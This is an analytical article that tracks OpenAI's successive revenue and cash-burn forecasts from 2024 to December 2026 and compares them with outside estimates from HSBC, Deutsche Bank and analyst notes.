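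Rolfes writes in the April note that "OpenAI's infrastructure obligations are fixed, but its revenue is not", and considers the mismatch manageable while growth speeds up and "existential" when it doesn't. Part of this argument is now out of date. Rolfes compared the $60 billion for Oracle with projected revenue of $53 billion in 2027, after OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets. OpenAI now expects $105 billion that year, and the full payments to Oracle will probably begin later. The general point still holds, because OpenAI needs another $105 billion from outsiders and can't carry out its plans unless they keep believing in them.

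The same disagreement reportedly existed inside OpenAI. In April 2026, press reports described friction between Altman and Friar over whether the company could pay for its future computing contracts if growth didn't pick up again. On 27 April the two issued a joint statement that called the reports "ridiculous". Rolfes took the denial as a sign that the reports were close to the truth, arguing that healthy companies don't need to announce that their leaders agree. The denial is weak evidence, since Altman and Friar would presumably have denied a false report too. By July OpenAI had raised its planned spending on computing by $150 billion, so if there was a dispute, whoever argued for caution lost it.

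Growth picked up in the third quarter, and the question Friar reportedly asked now applies to 2027. If revenue doubles to $70 billion instead of tripling to $105 billion, and OpenAI has already committed to the computing for the higher figure, its cash burn for the year rises from $40 billion to as much as $75 billion. If it started with $40 billion and received all of the March money, it would end 2027 with $53 billion instead of $88 billion. It would then have less than a year's cash left and would have to ask investors for more just after missing the forecast it gave them.

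## How OpenAI's forecasts have changed and how they have fared

News outlets have reported seven sets of OpenAI's long-range projections since October 2024. The company has usually raised its revenue forecast from one set to the next, but it has raised planned spending by more, so expected cash burn has grown even though sales have exceeded its plans.

| Cash flow, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2026 to 2030 |
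|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (profit or loss, not cash) | – | -14 | – | – | 14 | – | – |
| Early 2025 | -7 | -8 | -20 | -11 | 12 | 41 | 14 |
| September 2025 | -9 | -17 | -35 | -47 | -8 | 38 | -69 |
| February 2026 | -8 | -25 | -57 | -85 | -51 | 39 | -179 |
| May 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | about -305 |
| July 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | -278 |
| December 2026 | – | -45 | -40 | – | – | – | – |

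The Decoder published the yearly figures in the three complete rows, drawing on The Information's reporting. The 2025 figure in the February row is the actual result.

OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2025 to 2029 rose from $34 billion to $116 billion to $226 billion in about a year, but the first year of positive cash flow moved only from 2029 to 2030. The forecast surplus for 2030 hardly changed, going from $41 billion to $38 billion to $39 billion, while forecast revenue for that year rose from about $174 billion to $284 billion and planned payments from about $133 billion to $245 billion. OpenAI may be deciding how much cash 2030 should produce and planning to spend the rest. That is a guess, but either way the date is weak evidence about when the burn will end, because it stayed at 2030 when the forecast burn nearly doubled.

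The date is also a poor guide to when investors would get their money back. In the early 2025 forecast, the surpluses of 2029 and 2030 more than covered the cash OpenAI would burn from 2025 through 2028. In the February 2026 forecast, OpenAI would burn a net $187 billion from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030.

The October 2024 figures still circulate as if they were recent. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, for example, gives total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028 and a $14 billion profit in 2029. Its figure for OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue, $4 billion, is roughly what the company earned in 2024 and less than a third of what it earned in 2025. The forecast of $100 billion in revenue for 2029 matches what sources told the New York Times in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

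In the summer of 2025, OpenAI showed investors documents with a forecast operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028, Smith reported. The documents also put cash burn at 57% of revenue in 2026 and 2027, which fits the September row, so they probably contain the same forecast. If so, the expected operating loss for 2028 was about 1.6 times the expected cash burn. If that ratio still held in February 2026, a cash burn of $85 billion would imply an operating loss of about $134 billion, more than OpenAI's forecast revenue for 2028.

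### What drove each revision

The increase in September 2025 came mainly from the cost of computing power for training and running models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025). OpenAI also planned to put nearly $100 billion into its own data centres and chips by 2030, hoping to depend less on cloud providers and lower its costs later. The article lists $20 billion of additional pay in shares among the rising costs, but this can explain little of the extra cash burn because paying in shares uses no cash.

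In February 2026 the explanation was partly that OpenAI had to buy expensive computing at short notice in 2025. Training costs mattered more for the years ahead, and in five months OpenAI raised its forecast of them for 2026 from $19 billion to $32 billion.

The totals support this. In September 2025, OpenAI expected inference to cost more than $150 billion through 2030. (Fortune gave that amount as the cost of all computing, which can't be right, since OpenAI expected to pay out about $600 billion in total.) In February, it forecast $665 billion for running and training models, which leaves about $225 billion for inference after subtracting training. So the forecast for inference rose by at most about $75 billion, while total planned payments rose by $255 billion.

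| 2026 to 2030, $ billion | Revenue | Payments | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 535 | 604 | 69 |
| February 2026 | 680 | 859 | 179 |
| July 2026 | 840 | 1,118 | 278 |

Each of the two revisions came about five months after the previous forecast and raised projected revenue by around $150 billion and projected payments (revenue plus cash burn) by a little over $255 billion.

Some of the additional spending would pay for the computing needed to serve higher sales. But at the gross margins OpenAI forecasts, an extra dollar of revenue requires between 33 and 48 cents of inference and other direct costs, while OpenAI added $1.60 to $1.75 of payments for each extra dollar of revenue. Most of the additional spending must therefore have been for something else, such as research, equipment or capacity for later years.

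Nobody has publicly explained the jump to $305 billion in May 2026. It came soon after OpenAI and Microsoft capped the revenue share, which should have reduced the burn, so OpenAI must have added a lot of spending at the same time.

### The July 2026 presentation

OpenAI prepared the July figures for a computing deal, and the Financial Times reported them in September. They were meant for a company deciding whether to supply OpenAI with computing power or help pay for it. Such a company wants to know that OpenAI will need the capacity and be able to pay for it, so OpenAI had much the same reasons to present optimistic figures as it does with investors.

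The forecast cash burn of $278 billion was $27 billion lower than the May forecast but $99 billion higher than the February one. Stan found it odd that the press treated a forecast that had improved since May as alarming.

The improvement since May came partly from better sales, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026). Annualized revenue grew by about 20% in July alone, after OpenAI released new models. Price cuts partly offset the improvement.

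The forecast also puts total revenue for 2026 to 2030 at about $840 billion. Growth at a constant annual rate from $36 billion to $350 billion would produce only $760 billion, so OpenAI expected much of the growth to come early. If revenue grew at a constant rate only after 2027, it would have to be about $90 billion in 2027 to give the published total. That is well above the $62 billion in the February forecast and a little below the $105 billion in the December forecast.

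No yearly split of the $278 billion seems to be public, and neither Stan nor 鲍 reports whether OpenAI still expected positive cash flow in 2030. If that total still holds, subtracting December's figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion of cash burn for the remaining three years.

| Cash flow in 2030, $ billion | Total for 2028 and 2029 | Average for 2028 and 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 39, as forecast in February | -232 | -116 |
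| 0 | -193 | -97 |
| -64, the same as in each of the two years before | -129 | -64 |

The first case requires the cash burn to nearly triple after 2027 and then turn into a surplus. If OpenAI burned about the same amount in 2028 and 2029, its cash flow would have to improve by $155 billion in 2030. Revenue would rise by about $120 billion that year, so OpenAI would also have to cut its cash spending by about $35 billion. It could avoid that cut only if most of the burn fell in 2028. Cash flow near zero would be easier to reach, because spending could still rise slightly.

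OpenAI reportedly expected the money from its March funding round to run out in 2028 at the earliest. This is consistent with heavy spending in 2028 but isn't evidence about 2030.

The $278 billion is most naturally read as the net total for the five years, but it could be the sum of only the years in which OpenAI expected to burn cash. In that case, the comparable February figure would be $218 billion, the forecast would have worsened by $60 billion, and OpenAI could also have forecast a surplus in 2030 that the $278 billion excludes.

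OpenAI's February forecast is the last with a published figure for 2030, so it is unknown whether the company still expects positive cash flow that year. A profit in 2030 is even more doubtful, because OpenAI's operating losses have been larger than its cash burn.

### The December 2026 update

On 1 December 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is 80% above the February forecast, and the 2027 figure is 30% below it. The two-year total of $85 billion is close to the $82 billion OpenAI forecast in February.

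| $ billion | Revenue | Payments | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, February forecast | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| 2026, December forecast | 35 | 80 | 45 |
| 2027, February forecast | 62 | 119 | 57 |
| 2027, December forecast | 105 | 145 | 40 |

The totals are similar because OpenAI now expects both $48 billion more revenue and $51 billion more in payments over the two years. Most of the overrun has already happened, since 2026 is almost over, but the improvement in 2027 depends on revenue tripling.

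This is nevertheless the first published forecast to lower the expected cash burn for 2027, which earlier ones had raised from $20 billion to $35 billion and then to $57 billion. The estimate for 2026 has meanwhile risen from $8 billion to $17 billion, then $25 billion and now $45 billion. OpenAI may have moved some payments forward, such as deposits on computing it will use next year. That would increase the burn in 2026 and reduce it in 2027 without changing the overall cost of the business.

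杨 partly blames the overrun on hardware, including the Jalapeño chip and a consumer device. In 2025 OpenAI presented its own chips as a way to save money, but so far they have added to its costs. 金融界 relays The Information's view that the faster cash burn could force OpenAI to reconsider which parts of its business to prioritize.

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, less than a sixth of what it then expected for the whole year. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026*, OpenAI would not have needed to raise money soon at that pace, but its cash burn could swing from quarter to quarter. To reach $45 billion for the year, it has to burn more than $41 billion in the other three quarters, an average of nearly $14 billion each.

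OpenAI can afford this for now. It had $40 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, $73 billion at the end of March and more than $100 billion at the end of September. If it burned the same amount in each of the last three quarters, it must have taken in at least $90 billion of new money by September. Unless some of that was borrowed, investors had delivered about 75% of the $122 billion they promised in March, so they can no longer withhold half of it.

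If the fourth quarter were like the previous two, OpenAI would start 2027 with about $97 billion, including the $11 billion raised in the autumn. It would end that year with about $57 billion, or $88 billion if the rest of the March money comes in.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

OpenAI's total revenue has met or beaten its forecasts, and its costs have usually exceeded them.

| $ billion | Revenue | Cash burn |
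|---|---|---|
| 2025, as forecast early that year | about 12.7 | 7 |
| 2025, as forecast in September 2025 | 13 | 9 |
| **2025, result** | **13.1** | **8** |
| 2026, as forecast early in 2025 | – | 8 |
| 2026, as forecast in September 2025 | 30 | 17 |
| 2026, as forecast in February 2026 | 30 | 25 |
| **2026, as expected in December** | **35** | **45** |

OpenAI has a good record of meeting its revenue forecasts. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in the autumn of 2025 that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it. When the host suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about '27?" At the time, OpenAI was forecasting $60 billion for 2027. It has since raised that forecast to $105 billion.

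But all the successful forecasts were short-range. OpenAI made its September 2025 forecast when only about four months of the year remained. Its forecast of $30 billion for 2026 was a better test because OpenAI made it before the year began, and revenue will probably exceed it by about 17%. No forecast for 2027 or later can be checked yet, and the case for break-even depends entirely on those years.

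OpenAI also had fewer ChatGPT users at the end of 2025 than it wanted, and it is almost certain to miss its advertising forecast for 2026, which Rolfes gives as $2.5 billion. Advertising began in February, and its revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August. Even if it had earned at that rate from the first day, OpenAI would need nearly $2 billion in the last four months of the year to meet the forecast, close to six times the August pace.

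The record on costs is much worse. In October 2024, OpenAI expected to lose $44 billion from 2023 to 2028. Its operating losses from the start of 2024 to September 2026 already come to about $65 billion, or roughly $50 billion excluding stock compensation. According to the 2024 documents, OpenAI also expected to spend $200 billion by the end of the decade, with 60% to 80% of it ($120 billion to $160 billion) going to training and running models. Its February 2026 forecast for training and running models was at least four times as high.

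Cash burn in 2025 was an exception. It was $1 billion below the September forecast even though the gross margin was 13 points below target. Credits from Microsoft replaced some cash payments and unpaid bills delayed others, so cash burn did not reflect the full cost overrun.

On a favourable reading of the difference between revenue and costs, OpenAI sold more than expected, could raise money easily and chose to invest in further growth, but could have met its cost forecasts by spending less. This is plausible for research and chips, where OpenAI decides how much to spend. It is less convincing for the expensive computing that OpenAI bought in 2025 because it had underestimated how much it needed to serve existing customers.

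On either reading, OpenAI has so far spent the gains from better sales rather than using them to reduce its cash burn. Anyone who expected better sales to lower the February figure for 2026 cash burn would have been wrong by $20 billion within ten months.

### HSBC's model

In November 2025 the British bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI still wouldn't be profitable by 2030 and would have a funding gap of $207 billion. Lichtenberg (2025) explained in *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030* that the bank's analysts had just added OpenAI's new contracts with Microsoft and Amazon to their model.

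HSBC forecast that OpenAI's revenue would reach about $213 billion in 2030, which Gizmodo pointed out was more than OpenAI was forecasting at the time. HSBC assumed that 44% of the world's adults would use OpenAI's products by 2030, up from 10% in 2025, and that a tenth of the users would pay. It also assumed that companies with large language models would take 2% of the digital advertising market.

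The poor result came from costs. HSBC estimated that cloud and AI infrastructure would cost OpenAI $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030. In September, OpenAI had expected to spend only $604 billion in total from 2026 to 2030, but it made that forecast before signing several of its largest contracts, which HSBC assumed it would honour.

Press accounts conflict on how HSBC calculated the $207 billion gap. Techzine describes $282 billion of free cash flow as money left over after costs, to which HSBC added $26 billion from Nvidia's investment and the sale of AMD shares, $24 billion of unused credit and share facilities, and $17.5 billion of cash. That total would fall more than $440 billion short of the $792 billion in infrastructure costs. Lichtenberg writes instead that cumulative free cash flow would be negative. This is almost certainly right, because subtracting the other items from a $282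 billion deficit leaves about $215 billion, close to HSBC's figure.

HSBC estimated that OpenAI would burn $282 billion to the end of 2030, when OpenAI's own forecast was $69 billion. Eight months later, in its July presentation, OpenAI forecast $278 billion.

The agreement is partly luck, because most of the inputs have changed.

| | HSBC, November 2025 | OpenAI's latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2030 | $213bn | $350bn |
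| Computing and infrastructure to 2030 | $792bn | about $856bn |
| Share of users who pay | 10% by 2030 | about 8% now |
| Cash burn to 2030 | $282bn | $278bn |

OpenAI expects far more revenue than HSBC forecast for it, and only slightly higher infrastructure costs. Those two differences alone would make its cash burn much smaller than HSBC forecast. But the two forecasts may not use the same categories, and OpenAI probably plans to spend more on staff, marketing and products than HSBC assumed.

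HSBC's assumption about paying users now looks cautious. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, 金融界 reports. The paying share has therefore risen from about 5% at the start of 2026 to about 8% in less than a year, more than halfway to HSBC's figure for 2030. If the world has about six billion adults, HSBC's 44% is about 2.6 billion people, close to OpenAI's target of 2.75 billion.

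The bank was far more cautious than OpenAI about advertising. The digital advertising market would have to be worth about $5 trillion a year for the $102 billion in OpenAI's February forecast to be 2% of it.

HSBC also calculated that another 500 million users would add only about $36 billion of revenue by 2030, according to Fudzilla, but that doubling the paying share of users to 20% would add $194 billion. That would cover nearly the whole gap, before the cost of serving the extra subscribers. Even under favourable assumptions, HSBC thought OpenAI would still need new capital after 2030.

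Since then OpenAI has raised $133 billion, nearly two thirds of the $207 billion funding gap. Some of that money probably came from Nvidia's investment, which HSBC had already counted. The gap is therefore a much smaller objection than it was in 2025. The forecast that OpenAI won't make a profit by 2030 doesn't depend on funding, and nothing published since contradicts it.

### Other outside estimates

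Deutsche Bank projected that OpenAI would have a total of $143 billion of negative free cash flow through 2029. Landes still quoted that figure in *OpenAI's $34 Billion Burn* after the audited accounts leaked in June 2026, and called it a projection of losses. It was already out of date, since in February OpenAI itself had forecast $226 billion for 2025 to 2029. On the December figures, OpenAI will have burned $93 billion from 2025 to 2027, which would leave only $50 billion of Deutsche Bank's total for 2028 and 2029.

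Rolfes's June 2026 note makes a larger error by putting OpenAI's cumulative cash burn through 2030 at $665 billion. That figure is the amount OpenAI planned to spend on running and training models, and its revenue would cover most of it.

The same note more usefully calculates how much free cash flow the $852 billion valuation from March requires. Assuming that investors want a return of 10% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year after the forecast period, Rolfes finds that OpenAI needs $95 billion to $105 billion in 2030. On these assumptions, cash flow of $100 billion in 2030 that then grows by 3% a year is worth $100 billion × 1.03 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or about $1.47 trillion, at the end of 2030. Discounted to the middle of 2026, that is about $960 billion, and subtracting the cash OpenAI burns in the meantime brings it down towards the valuation.

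By the same formula, the $39 billion that OpenAI forecast for 2030 is worth about $370 billion in 2026. This estimate is too low, because a company whose revenue had just grown by 54% would be unlikely to slow to 3% growth the next year. But it shows that positive cash flow in 2030 is not enough to justify the price investors paid. They are also counting on rapid growth in the 2030s.

Rolfes compared the valuation with projections for 2030 based on the first quarter of 2026, which put revenue at $90 billion to $120 billion and cash burn at $10 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI now expects to reach that revenue in 2027, so the revenue projection now looks too low. In the note's favourable case, OpenAI's own chip arrives on time and its gross margin reaches 45%. Rolfes expected OpenAI to break even two to four years after Anthropic, depending on the margin.

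Rolfes also listed developments that would improve the rating if OpenAI's prospectus confirmed any two of them. One was a gross margin above 40% in the second or third quarter, but those margins are still not public. Another was business customers providing more than half of revenue, which Sacra reports they now do.

Other favourable outside assessments are mostly based on margins and don't include a yearly forecast. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* notes that the accounts Zitron obtained show a positive and improving gross margin, and argues that companies in that position only need to grow very fast to earn back the cost of training.

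The argument is sound within limits, but OpenAI's audited margin probably leaves out much of the cost of free users. The argument also depends on training and other costs growing more slowly than the profit on sales, which hasn't happened so far. OpenAI expects that to begin in 2027, but only barely. In the December forecast, revenue rises by $70 billion that year and payments by $65 billion.
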